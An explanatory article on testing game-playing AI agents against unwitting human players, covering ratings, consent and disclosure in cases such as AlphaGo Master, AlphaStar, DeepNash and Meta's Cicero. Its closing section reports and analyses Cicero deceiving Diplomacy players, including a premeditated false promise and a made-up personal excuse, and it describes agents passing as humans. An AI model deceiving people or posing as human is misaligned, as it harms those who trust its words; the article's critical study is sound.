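# Testing game-playing AI agents on people who do not know they are playing one

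## What does it mean to test an agent on unwitting players?

Since 2016, AI developers have entered game-playing programs in public online matches against people who did not know they were facing a machine. The developers mostly wanted to measure how well the programs do against ordinary players who are playing as they normally would. People may play differently when they know their opponent is a machine, so the developers did not reveal which opponent was the machine. The practice raises questions about consent and about fairness to people whose rankings are at stake. It is also a small-scale precedent for testing more capable agents on the public.

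In 2019, the AI laboratory DeepMind tested its program AlphaStar in ranked games of StarCraft II on the European servers. StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, all in real time. The matchmaking system pairs players of about the same strength, and the result changes both players' ratings. Players agreed to a possible match with AlphaStar by clicking an opt-in button in a pop-up window. AlphaStar played under an anonymous account name, which did little to identify it because many human players used one too. Blizzard, the game's publisher, told players in its notice *DeepMind Research on Ladder* that these games would count as usual and that it would not reveal when or how often AlphaStar was playing.

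The person in that match was an unwitting player, meaning someone who does not know, during a given match, that an opponent or partner is an AI agent. A player who agreed beforehand that this might happen still counts as unwitting. A test that deliberately keeps its human opponents unwitting is a blind test.

### Ladders and ratings

A ladder is a game's public ranked mode. Every player on it has a rating, which estimates their strength from past results and changes after each game. The matchmaking system pairs players whose ratings are as close as the supply of players online allows. A developer with an account and a program that can operate the game gets a stream of opponents at roughly the right level, without inviting or choosing them.

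Chess and Go servers mostly use the Elo system or a relative of it. The system first turns two ratings into a prediction:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

$R_a$ and $R_b$ are the current ratings of players *a* and *b*, and $E$ is the expected score of player *a*, meaning the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 10/11, or about 0.91. After the game the system corrects the rating:

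$$R_a' = R_a + K(S - E)$$

$S$ is the actual score (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), $R_a'$ is the new rating, and $K$ is a constant that limits how much one game can change it. If both players have the same $K$, player *b*'s rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) applied these equations to two months of ranked games in Generals.io, an online war game played on a grid. They started everyone at 1500 and calculated the ratings with $K$ set to 10, 20 and 40. By their rule of thumb, a rating reflects about the last $400/K$ games, which is about 40 games when $K$ is 10 and 10 games when $K$ is 40.

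The formula also gives the number of rating points an opponent can lose to a hidden agent. With $K = 20$, suppose a player rated 1500 loses to an agent that plays at the level of 1900. If the agent's account already shows 1900, the player's expected score was 1/11 and the player loses just under 2 points. If the account is new and still shows 1500, the expected score was 0.5 and the player loses 10. Ladders that track how uncertain each rating is can reduce this loss, because they give less weight to a result against an opponent whose rating is uncertain.

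StarCraft II's rating, called MMR, uses a different scale from Elo. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the model that Blizzard supplied. For two well-established players, the probability of a win is approximately $\Phi((r - r_i)/568)$, where $r$ and $r_i$ are the two ratings and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A player with a 400-point lead would therefore win about 76% of the time, compared with 91% under Elo. Ratings from different ladders are therefore not comparable, and even within one ladder a rating only describes a player relative to the other people on it.

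### How an agent learns, and when it stops

Programs played on ladders before any of them used machine learning. One long-standing Generals.io bot, Human.exe, runs through about thirty hand-written plans in a fixed order every turn and plays the first one that applies. A learning agent instead gets its way of playing from training. Its core is a neural network, a large mathematical function that takes in what the player can see and outputs a move. Training adjusts the network's millions of parameters.

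DeepMind trained AlphaStar in two stages. In the first, imitation, the network predicted each next action in 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top fifth of the ladder, and the training procedure adjusted the parameters to bring the predictions closer to what the human did. The second stage was reinforcement learning through self-play, in which agents play copies and past versions of themselves, a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and the adjustments make the choices that led to wins more likely. Imitation is optional. Straka and colleagues started from random parameters and had one network play both sides for seven days on four graphics processors. At the start, they had to place the two bases close together, because a program that moves at random almost never finds a distant enemy base, and without wins it has nothing to learn from.

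An agent is frozen once its developer stops adjusting its parameters. Blizzard told players that AlphaStar would not learn from its ladder games, and Straka and colleagues used a single saved copy of their agent throughout their two-month test. A frozen agent still responds to what an opponent does during a game, and AlphaStar's network carries a memory of everything it has seen in the current match, but a frozen agent carries nothing over to the next game. Its rating therefore estimates the strength of a single, unchanging agent. Nor does a frozen agent use the people on the ladder to improve, although DeepMind did keep recordings of AlphaStar's games against them for research.

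*Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents did most of the research on playing Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an eight-player card game. This included building a simulator of the game and training a player called TavernAgent. Over two weeks, TavernAgent played 392 ranked games on Ma and Wang's own account, with a human pressing the keys the program named and making no decisions. The system logged the games, adjusted its simulated opponents to resemble the people TavernAgent had met, trained a new version and returned it to ranked play. The program never changed during a match, but opponents' games shaped later versions, which the StarCraft II players had been promised would not happen.

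### Why developers want human opponents

An agent that trains against itself can get better at beating itself without getting better at the game. Strategies in a game like StarCraft II can form a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so an agent in self-play may keep changing strategy without making progress. Vinyals and colleagues measured something close to this in a simplified version of their set-up. Plain self-play produced an agent with an internal Elo rating of 1,519, almost level with the 1,540 of an agent trained against their preferred mixture of opponents. But the self-play agent kept forgetting how to beat versions of itself it had once beaten. Its win rate against the past version it found hardest averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the agent trained on the mixture. Data from human games mattered even more. An agent trained without any human data had a rating of only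 149, below the 418 of the easiest computer opponent that ships with the game.

DeepMind's remedy was a league of agents, some of which trained only to find the weaknesses of others. That helps, but the developers still made every opponent in the league, and a simulated test can have flaws that its own results don't reveal. TavernAgent's tenth version won 24.2% of its simulated test games, nearly twice as many as the previous version. On the live ladder, its rating then fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. Ma and Wang attribute the fall partly to technical failures, which affected 18 of those games, and partly to a weakness in the early and middle game that the simulated test had not exposed.

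People also adapt, while most training opponents adapt only in ways their designers planned for. *VGC-Bench* (2025), a study of competitive Pokémon battles, tested an agent against human players. The agent won all five games against an intermediate player and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players who faced it repeatedly learned to beat it.

Self-play can still produce an agent that does well against people. The Generals.io agent was trained without any human games and came first in all ten weekly standings while it was on the ladder. But its developers had no good way of knowing that it would do so before it played there.

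A ladder also compares the agent with far more people. In December 2018, an early version of AlphaStar played five games against each of two professionals, who knew they were playing an AI. Those games measured its performance against only two people, while a ladder rating ranks an agent among all rated players. The European StarCraft II server had about 90,000 active rated players in 2019.

Straka and colleagues' agent played 1,147 rated games against 173 accounts, and 249 of those games were against one very strong human. Its place among the 14,616 people active on the ladder is inferred indirectly, through chains of shared opponents. This inference is valid to the extent that a single number captures strength, which it does not when strategies are circular. A high rating is good evidence of the agent's average results against the people the matchmaker assigns, but much weaker evidence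 of how it would do against a particular person who had studied it.

### What a player can know

Researchers can test an agent against people without hiding it from them, since a ladder could label the agent's account. There are several arrangements between labeling the account and telling players nothing, and they differ in what the player knows during the match and whether the player had a say in taking part.

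| What the player hears | Knows during the match? | Agreed beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Told in this match: "this opponent is an AI agent" (per-match disclosure) | Yes | Yes, if free to decline the game |
| Told it may happen, and agreed (an opt-in pool) | Knows it is possible, not which match | Yes |
| Told by a site notice that agents may be present or that research takes place | At most that it is possible, and only after reading the notice | Not explicitly |
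| Told afterwards (debriefing) | No | No, though the player may be able to object or withdraw data |
| Never told | No, short of guessing | No |

Not knowing and not consenting are separate things, and much of the argument about these tests goes wrong by confusing them. The StarCraft II player at the start had consented but did not know. A player can also know without having consented. One of the two accounts of the Generals.io agent was named Average Joe, which gave no sign that it was an agent, but someone who meets the same opponent 249 times in two months may well work out what it is without ever having been asked to take part.

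Both complaints apply when a player neither knows about the test nor has agreed to it. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) observe in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the people who played DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash online did not know that an official evaluation was going on. Ma and Wang's paragraph on ethics covers the ownership of the account, the lack of a commercial purpose and the use of official plug-in features, but does not mention telling the seven other people in each game about the agent.

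Site notices make it harder to say who counts as an unwitting player. A person who never read the notice knows no more during the match than someone playing on a site without one. A person who read it and kept playing has accepted something, but it is hard to say how much, because the notice may not mention when the agent plays, how strong it is or what happens to the record of the game.

### The main cases

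- December 2016 to January 2017: AlphaGo Master, a Go program from DeepMind, on two Asian Go servers.
- 2019: AlphaStar, on the European StarCraft II ladder.
- April 2022: DeepNash, on the games site Gravon, as Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) report in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.
- August to October 2022: Cicero, an agent from Meta for the negotiation game Diplomacy, in an online league on webDiplomacy.net.
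- April to June 2026: the Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues, on the public one-against-one ladder.
- 2026: TavernAgent, on the ranked ladder of Hearthstone Battlegrounds.

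## How did DeepMind test its agents on public game servers?

DeepMind ran the first three tests on that list. As far as published accounts show, only the StarCraft II players had a chance to agree beforehand. DeepMind gave no general notice to the Go professionals who lost to AlphaGo. For the Stratego test, DeepMind thanks the owner of the games site for access but does not describe what the players knew in the main text of its paper. So the tests did not become steadily more open over the years.

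### AlphaGo on Tygem and FoxGo

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top players of the board game Go, in a public match in March 2016, and other Go players soon wanted to play it. That May, a user in the forum thread *AlphaGo playing on Tygem or a silly rumor* (2016) passed on a statement by Aja Huang, AlphaGo's lead programmer. Huang had written that DeepMind had not decided to put AlphaGo online, but that if it did, the account would be AlphaGo(P) on the Korean server Tygem and AlphaGoBot on the server KGS. The American Go E-Journal reported that when an audience asked Huang and a colleague that summer when AlphaGoBot would be available, they answered "Under discussion", as they did to most questions.

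Opponents would have known from either name what they were playing, but DeepMind used neither. On 29 December 2016, an account named Magister began beating professionals on Tygem. It was renamed Master the next day, and on 1 January 2017, after 30 games, it moved to the Chinese server FoxGo. People who remembered Huang's statement had some reason to think that this was somebody else's program. In *Who's playing in Tygem?*, a forum thread that followed the games as they happened, pookpooi listed five other programs of professional strength, including AlphaGo. Another user tried to find an interpretation of Huang's statement that would not make it a lie.

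It is unclear who gave permission for the games. On Tygem, Master's name ended in "(P)", as did the names of most of the professionals it played there. On FoxGo, the account had a crown mark that a rival program, Xing Tian, lacked, and forum users thought the crown indicated a link to AlphaGo. The server's staff may have had to grant such marks, in which case someone there knew what Master was, but that is a guess. According to China Daily's *Secret identity of Go 'master' revealed*, Google executives had visited the Chinese Go Association in December and met some of the country's best players, but the newspaper did not connect the visit with the games.

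DeepMind made no announcement to the players in advance. There was at least one partial exception. The Wall Street Journal reported that Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, had advance word that Master was a version of AlphaGo, but it is uncertain whether he heard this before his first game.

The professionals also had more choice than people on a ladder, where the matchmaking system assigns the opponent. They could see Master's name and record before deciding whether to play it, and many played it more than once. Park Junghwan of South Korea lost five games to it, and Meng Tailing of China lost four. The professionals did not know what Master was when they chose to play, but from the second or third day they knew it was an extraordinary opponent.

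The games were fast. On Tygem most players had three overtime periods of 20 seconds. A player who takes longer than 20 seconds over a move uses up a period, and a player with no periods left loses. On FoxGo players usually had one minute plus three periods of 30 seconds, though Nie Weiping, who was 64, got periods of a full minute. Master played about ten games a day, roughly between 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. China time, and more than 4,000 people watched its game against Iyama Yuta of Japan. A person entered the moves AlphaGo chose. Huang and Fan Hui, a professional player on the DeepMind team, later disclosed that this operator had entered a different move by mistake in the 9th and 39th games, both of which Master won.

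AlphaGo won all or nearly all of its other games too. Fortune (2017) gave the record as 60–0, as did Bambusch (2017) in *Mysterious Tygem user Master(P) turns out to be AlphaGo*, an article for the European Go Federation. In 45 of the 60 games the opponent resigned, and two were decided by half a point. Reports differ on a game against Chen Yaoye. Scientific American's *Secret Test of Google AI Bot Stops Top Go Players*, a reprint of a news report from the journal Nature, mentioned accounts that the game had counted as a tie because Chen's network connection timed out. The list of 60 games has three wins over Chen and no tie. Both versions can be right if the list omits the interrupted game.

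Players worked out that Master was a program well before they knew whose. It answered almost every move in about five seconds, and Yu Bin, the head coach of China's national team, ruled out a human player because of its speed and unbroken run of wins. A Wall Street Journal article excerpted by HPCwire (2017) likewise reported that by the time Master beat Ke Jie that week, it had to be a computer, but nobody could tell whose. Gu Li, a leading Chinese professional and a co-founder of FoxGo, lost to Master and then offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) to any human who could beat it, but nobody won the money.

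This makes the AlphaGo test only partly blind. The first opponents on 29 December probably didn't suspect they were playing a machine, since the account was new and had no record. By the last two days, most opponents must have assumed they were, but DeepMind still concealed its involvement and the fact that the games were a test.

The secret ended in two steps on 4 January. First, a message in the server's chat identified the account's operator as Huang of AlphaGo. China Daily and other reports place the message between the 59th win and the final game, against Gu Li, which means Gu played after the operator had named himself. Later that day, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, confirmed the news on Twitter. Scientific American and Bambusch credited the disclosure to him and did not mention the chat message. The message did not convince everyone at once. Bonobo, in *Who's playing in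 Tygem?*, wondered whether the player might be a human with a program's help.

American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo confirmed as Master/Magister* (2017) reproduced most of Hassabis's statement. He called the games unofficial and said DeepMind had played them to check that its new prototype was "working as well as we hoped". He praised the new moves, quoted Gu Li's hope that humans and AI would explore Go together, and promised official full-length games later in the year. He did not explain why DeepMind had hidden the program or why it had dropped the account names Huang had mentioned. In May 2017 the same version beat Ke Jie 3–0 in an openly announced match.

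### AlphaStar on the European ladder

By 2019, DeepMind was working with a game's publisher, and the paperwork was much better. Blizzard runs StarCraft II's online service, Battle.net, and announced the AlphaStar test itself. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, dates the announcement to 10 July. Most of what players knew about the test came from that notice. Besides the opt-in, the effect on ratings and the promise that AlphaStar would not learn from the matches, Blizzard set out these terms:

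- Players could change their minds at any time with a button on the one-against-one menu. Blizzard repeated this for anyone who had pressed the wrong button by accident.
- The anonymity would let DeepMind assess AlphaStar against people using "their usual mix of strategies" and keep conditions the same from match to match.
- The normal matchmaking rules would apply. Opting in made a match possible, but nobody could ask for one. Several experimental versions would play "a small number of games", only one against one and only in Europe.
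- DeepMind would use the recordings, known as replays, to assess AlphaStar and to illustrate points about its play, and would publish them with a peer-reviewed paper. Players with questions about their personal data could write to an address at DeepMind.
- The plans might change as the research went on.

Blizzard did not say how many games the agents would play in total or how strong they would be. It did not promise to tell individual players afterwards that they had faced one. It also did not say how an account would respond if an opponent asked whether it was AlphaStar.

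Vinyals and colleagues do not report how many people opted in. They write only, in a parenthesis in the Methods section, that "the majority of players opted in", and do not specify which group of players they mean. If they meant the roughly 90,000 rated players on the European server, at least 45,000 people agreed. DeepMind played 360 games in total, so at most about one in 125 of those people would have met the agent. Whether clicking the button was valid consent is a separate question.

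StarCraft II players play as one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), each with its own units. DeepMind trained a separate agent for each race and tested all three agents at three stages of training.

| Version | Training | Games per race | Starting point | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Imitation of human games only | 30 | New, unranked account | Average rating 3,699, above 84% of players |
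| Mid | 27 days in the league of agents | 60 | New, unranked account | Top 0.5% |
| Final | 44 days in the league | 30 | Accounts with ratings based on Mid's | Above 99.8% of players |

DeepMind did not give the agents their opponents' identities, so the test was blind on both sides. The agents played on only four of the seven maps then in use. Blizzard had changed the map selection a few weeks before the test, and DeepMind used only the maps kept from the old selection instead of retraining the agents. Human players can also exclude up to three maps, so playing on four did not distinguish the agents' accounts from those of humans.

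The final versions won 25 of 30 games as Protoss (rating 6,275), 18 of 30 as Terran (6,048) and 18 of 30 as Zerg (5,835). All three ratings were within Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in a region. Blizzard and professional players had advised that 60 games would be enough to rate a new professional-level player. Each final agent played 30, although its starting rating drew on its predecessor's 60 games.

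### How players found the accounts

Players took less than three weeks to pick out the accounts. Gong (2019) reports in *Where's AlphaStar?* that by 28 July, Reddit users had settled on three suspects, all with "barcode" names made up of capital I's and small l's, which look nearly identical on screen. Such names are common, but these three accounts had each played exactly 60 games, winning 53, 53 and 52. Each Mid agent also played 60 games, which is good evidence that the Reddit users were right.

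Matching game totals exposed DeepMind's accounts, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Each account looked ordinary alone, but DeepMind was running three agents at once, one per race, and they accumulated games at the same pace. Their 88% combined win rate would also have attracted attention. It was high partly because the agents played on new accounts, which start out against opponents far below the agents' level. The final agents, which started near the top, won 68% of their games.

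Players found further clues in StarCraft II's replays, which show a finished match, including the opponent's commands. Human players assign units to control groups, each bound to a key, so that they can select an army with one press. The suspected accounts never seemed to use them. One Reddit user theorized that AlphaStar did use control groups but that replays did not show them because it sent commands through a programming interface. Vinyals and colleagues' description of that interface suggests a simpler explanation, that the agent could select any set of units directly and so did not need control groups.

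Korzekwa describes the experience of Lowko, a Dutch player who broadcasts his games. Near the end of one ladder match, Lowko noticed his opponent doing strange things, such as lifting its buildings off the ground when the game was clearly lost and dropping workers into his base to fight. Lowko won, and when he watched the replay he found odd behavior throughout, including the missing control groups. Other players posted replays in which the opponent walled itself into its own base or stuck with a tactic that was plainly failing. Korzekwa doubted that anyone had recognized the agent during a match, though some had done so afterwards. If he is right, the test kept most players from knowing they were facing an agent while they played, but it did not keep the accounts from being identified later.

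A player who knew the accounts could still affect the measurement by recognizing one in a later game and playing differently. Vinyals and colleagues report that the Mid agents lost their anonymity after 50 games. They stopped the test at 60 games, according to both their paper and the accounts' records. The Mid ratings were still rising then, so they are probably too low, and the last ten games for each race may not have been blind.

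DeepMind changed its approach for the final agents by spreading their games over several accounts and switching between accounts regularly. Using several accounts also let it run games in parallel. Instead of starting from zero, each account began with a rating drawn at random from the range of estimates for the Mid agents, so it met strong players immediately and did not stand out as a newcomer winning nine games in ten.

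With the games scattered over many accounts, no single Battle.net rating described an agent any longer. DeepMind calculated one itself, using the model of win probabilities that Blizzard had supplied:

$$\hat{r} = \arg\max_r \prod_i P(o_i \mid r, r_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is the result of game $i$, $r_i$ is the opponent's rating, and $\hat{r}$ is the rating that makes all the results together most probable. If all 30 opponents had the same rating, for example, an agent that won 18 games would be rated about 144 points above them, because $\Phi(144/568)$ is 0.6. An agent that won 25 would be rated about 550 points higher than the opponents. DeepMind checked the method on the last 200 matches of Dario Wünsch, a professional player and a co-author of the paper. The method gave him a rating of 6,334, compared with an average of 6,336 from Battle.net.

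Because DeepMind hid its agents, the published ratings of the final agents are its own estimates, though the check on Wünsch's games suggests that the estimates are sound.

The accounts sent their opponents very little chat, but Gong reports that all three often sent "gl hf", the usual StarCraft shorthand for "good luck, have fun". The neural network cannot have composed this, since its outputs were game commands that specified what to do, with which units, where, and when to look again. Presumably DeepMind's staff or a simple script sent it. The greeting is a courtesy between people, so sending it made the account look more like a person's.

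DeepMind ended the secrecy on 30 October 2019, when the paper came out. David Silver, who co-led the project, told Scientific American that the team had wanted something "like a blind experiment". As Blizzard had promised, DeepMind released the replays of all the games AlphaStar had played online, so players could check whether a match they suspected was among them. In the post that accompanied the paper, *AlphaStar* (2019), the team thanked the people who had played against the agent on Battle.net, which was a sort of debriefing but reached only those who went looking for it.

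### DeepNash on Gravon

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A player can see where the opponent's pieces stand but not what they are, so bluffing is a large part of the game. When two pieces meet, both players learn their ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board.

DeepNash learned Stratego only by playing against itself. DeepMind designed the training to approach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such a strategy gives players the best result they can guarantee whatever the opponent does. The training repeated three steps. It adjusted the rewards to discourage the agent from straying far from a reference strategy, let the agent learn until its strategy settled, and then made that strategy the new reference.

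This process provably reaches an equilibrium in simple games. DeepMind could not measure how close DeepNash came to one in Stratego, because that would require estimating the best possible reply to DeepNash, and the game is too large for that computation. So DeepMind had to judge the agent by its results against actual opponents.

Some of DeepNash's opponents knew they were playing an AI, and others were programs themselves. Vincent de Boer, a three-time Stratego world champion and a co-author of the paper, had worked with DeepMind since June 2021, helping to evaluate successive versions and find their weaknesses. DeepNash also played eight existing Stratego programs and won at least 97% of its games against each. But these programs played no better than human amateurs, so to see how DeepNash would do against experts, DeepMind tested it on Gravon, by far the largest online platform for Stratego.

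Thorsten Jungblut, the owner of Gravon, gave permission for the tests. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, DeepMind's team thanks him for access to the platform, for the chance to evaluate DeepNash against human experts, and for letting it use games from the site as illustrations.

DeepNash played 50 ranked matches on Gravon over two weeks in early April 2022 and won 42 of them (84%). Gravon uses the world championship's rating system, which is related to Elo, and requires players to face opponents of comparable strength before it ranks them. DeepNash came third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. Its 2022 rating was 1799, behind players rated 1868 and 1831. Its all-time rating was 1778, behind players rated 1876 and 1823, in a ranking that counts ranked games back to 2002.

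What DeepMind or Jungblut told the opponents is much harder to establish. The main text and acknowledgements do not mention a notice to players, an opt-in, or whether the account's name or profile identified it as a program. The clearest evidence is a later remark by Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues that the people who played DeepNash did not know an official evaluation was under way. But a player could have known or guessed that the account belonged to a program without knowing that DeepMind was recording the result for publication. It is therefore reasonable to treat the players as uninformed about the study, but uncertain whether they knew they were playing a program.

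The other two agents were unmasked, but the paper's main text mentions no breach of DeepNash's anonymity. DeepNash played 50 games in two weeks, while AlphaGo played 60 in one week before thousands of spectators. DeepMind disclosed the DeepNash test when it released the paper later in 2022.

That paper describes some of the opponents' games in detail. In one, DeepNash chased an opponent's strong piece with a low-ranking Scout, as if the Scout were its highest-ranking piece. The opponent brought up a Spy, the only piece that can defeat the highest-ranking piece by attacking it, and lost the Spy to the Scout. Blizzard had warned StarCraft II players that DeepMind might use their games in this way. For Gravon, the acknowledgements mention no permission other than Jungblut's.

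## How did Meta's Cicero negotiate with people who took it for a person?

In August 2022, Meta entered Cicero in an online league for Diplomacy, a game that people win largely by talking to each other. Cicero wrote to its opponents in English, and they answered as they would a person.

In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power at the start of the 20th century and compete for 34 supply centers, map regions that let a player keep armies and fleets. Anyone who holds 18 wins outright. Each turn starts with private one-to-one conversations in which players propose attacks, trade information and make promises. Then everyone submits orders at the same time. A unit attacking alone usually fails, so players need their neighbors' units to support them. But no promise is binding, and a player only learns whether an ally kept one when the orders take effect.

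Cicero's opponents had to decide every turn whether to believe what it wrote. They could also ask it direct questions, including about itself. A StarCraft II or Stratego player may misjudge where an army is or what a piece is, but never has to decide whether to believe a message from the agent.

The need for allies also made the agent harder to build. Self-play alone was enough for DeepNash, but the Meta team that built Cicero reports in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown et al., 2022) that it was not enough for games with several people. Even in a version of Diplomacy without talking, a self-taught agent that was superhuman in two-player games did poorly because its play didn't fit what human allies expected.

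### How Cicero wrote a message

Cicero combined a language model, which wrote messages, with a planning program, which chose moves. An "intent" connected the two. It was a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the person it was writing to. The team trained the language model on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 games on webDiplomacy.net, after the site had removed personal details. Cicero later played on the same site, so some of its opponents may have written some of those messages.

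To learn to write from a plan, the model needed a plan attached to each message, but the players had not recorded theirs. The moves they went on to make were an unreliable substitute, because people lie and change their minds. So the team trained a second model to infer the moves that a message implied. They left out of its training the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest, judged by how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" was to follow (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

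Even a false promise to move to Holland would ideally get the label "move to Holland". The language model learned to put whatever moves it was given into words. If the planner supplied Cicero's real moves, the message should describe them truthfully. Meta's claim that Cicero was honest rests mainly on this mechanism.

During a game, Cicero went through these steps for each message:

1. It predicted what the players would do, using a model that imitated people and took account of the board, recent moves and the conversations so far.
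2. It adjusted the predictions on the assumption that players also look after their own interests.
3. It chose its own moves as the best reply to the adjusted predictions, with a small preference for moves that fitted its conversations.
4. From the moves the recipient might plausibly make, it picked the one that would help Cicero most.
5. The language model wrote candidate messages based on both sets of moves, and filters rejected the bad ones.

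The second step was necessary because an agent that only imitates people is easy to deceive. In one position, the imitation model gave a 94% probability that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to ship the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave Belgium an 85% probability, because people in the training games mostly sent such thanks after a real agreement.

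Cicero's planning algorithm, piKL, corrects for this by assuming that each player $i$ tries to maximize

$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the player's strategy (a probability for each possible set of moves), $\pi_{-i}$ is everyone else's strategies, and $u_i$ is the player's expected score. $\tau_i$ is the imitation model's prediction, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the strategy departs from that prediction. The algorithm predicts that people will do what their conversations suggest when $\lambda$ is large, and whatever maximizes their expected score when it is small.

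Cicero chose its own moves $a_i$ by maximizing $u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i)$, with $\lambda$ set to 0.003, lower than the value it used to predict other people's moves. This gave Cicero only a weak reason to keep its word. Suppose a person in Cicero's position would be 90 times as likely to keep a promise as to break it. Keeping the promise then earns a bonus of $0.003 \times \ln 90$, or about 0.0135, over breaking it. The average score is 1/7, or about 0.143, so Cicero would break the promise if that raised its expected score by more than about a tenth of the average.

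Several filters screened Cicero's messages. Sixteen classifiers screened for nonsense, and another check screened for messages that contradicted the plan. A third kind of filter estimated how the recipient would react to each of eight candidate messages and, when the difference was large enough, rejected the three that were worst for Cicero. This was meant to stop Cicero from telling players it was about to attack them. The team also blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", because the model tended to make things up about its personal life and other matters outside the game.

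### The league on webDiplomacy

Cicero played 40 "blitz" games between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Each game allowed five minutes of negotiation per turn and took less than two hours. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, or about 130 per game, to 82 people.

Games ended after eight game years, and the seven players then split 100% in proportion to the square of the number of supply centers each held. Cicero averaged 25.8% and its opponents 12.4%. It came 10th of 83 by average score, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game with it. Among the 19 participants with at least five games, it came second, behind a person who averaged 35% over 11 games. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league, which had 21 participants.

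According to the list of scores that Brown and colleagues published, 45 of Cicero's 82 opponents played more than one game with it, and two played 11. The 18 people who played it at least five times filled 129 of the 240 opponents' seats, more than half. But they had little chance to recognize its account from one game to the next, because the site hid usernames during games.

The site's owners cooperated with Meta. Kestas, a co-owner, says in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that Meta replaced the site's dated interface with one that worked on phones, and that the change was very popular. He also says he delivered batches of redacted game data to the company.

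### What Meta told the players

webDiplomacy had a general notice saying that the site took part in AI research and that some game modes let people play against AI agents. Nobody told the league players that Cicero was in a particular game. The notice may even have pointed them away from the league. When the site first introduced bots, zultar, in *AI bots on webDiplomacy*, a post on its forum, presented them as substitutes for players in "gunboat" games, the version without talking. Someone who remembered that post would have had little reason to expect a bot that negotiated.

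Brown and colleagues say they did not tell players that a bot was playing because they wanted to see how well Cicero could pass as a human in a blind test, and because they expected disclosure to make the evaluation unfair. They thought players who knew about the bot would try to find it and would then be biased for or against cooperating with it. They had seen signs of this in earlier experiments where players could not talk to each other, when several people commented that they had tried to identify the agent to attack it.

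After the experiments ended, the team told all the participants that they had played with an AI agent. A person who played with Cicero on the first day waited at least eight weeks to find out. The team also asked participants for consent to publish their conversations and gave them ways to contact the authors. This was a much fuller debriefing than AlphaStar's opponents got, but the consent was for publication, and the team requested it too late for anyone to decline a game.

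Hardly anyone appears to have suspected that Cicero was an AI. Bakhtin and colleagues found no message sent during a game that indicated a player thought they were playing with one. One player mentioned in a chat after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread. The team thinks Cicero was helped by the time pressure and because people sometimes make similar mistakes. However, players may have had suspicions they didn't write down, and anyone who hoped to exploit a bot would have had a good reason to keep quiet.

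### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Andrew Goff, a leading Diplomacy player who worked on the project, told Vice that Cicero played better when it did not lie. He said it learned not to volunteer information without a purpose, but usually answered specific questions honestly.

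Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, dispute this. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some end other than telling the truth, so an AI system can deceive without having beliefs or intentions of its own. They went through Meta's game transcripts and found many cases that the original paper had not reported. They highlight these:

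- As France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England was convinced, it reported back to Germany that they were ready to attack.
- In the same game, it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.
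- After a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. It said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

Cicero's design makes the broken agreements unsurprising. It recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and it had only a weak preference for moves that fitted its conversations. A promise could therefore match Cicero's plan when it was made but not the orders Cicero gave a few minutes later. This is compatible with the narrow claim that Cicero described its plans truthfully at the time, but not with the stronger claim, which Park and colleagues attribute to Meta's Mike Lewis, that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies, unless "intentionally" is read very narrowly.

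The North Sea case is more serious. Park and colleagues call it premeditated and argue that a change of mind cannot explain it, because Cicero made the plan with Germany first. That order is good evidence that the promise to England was false from the start, but weaker evidence that Cicero planned the lie. The planner only chose moves for the current turn. For later turns, Cicero used moves predicted by a model that imitated people, so a promise about those turns could just be something players typically say. In these fast games, a separate machine handled each conversation, and its information about the other conversations could be slightly out of date. Bakhtin and colleagues add that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect a relationship over the course of a game, which makes deliberate long-term deception unlikely.

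None of this helped the person playing England. One part of the design also supports the critics' case. A filter predicted how each message would change the recipient's moves and rejected those with bad consequences for Cicero. It was meant to prevent leaks, but a misleading message that left a neighbor undefended would also have scored well.

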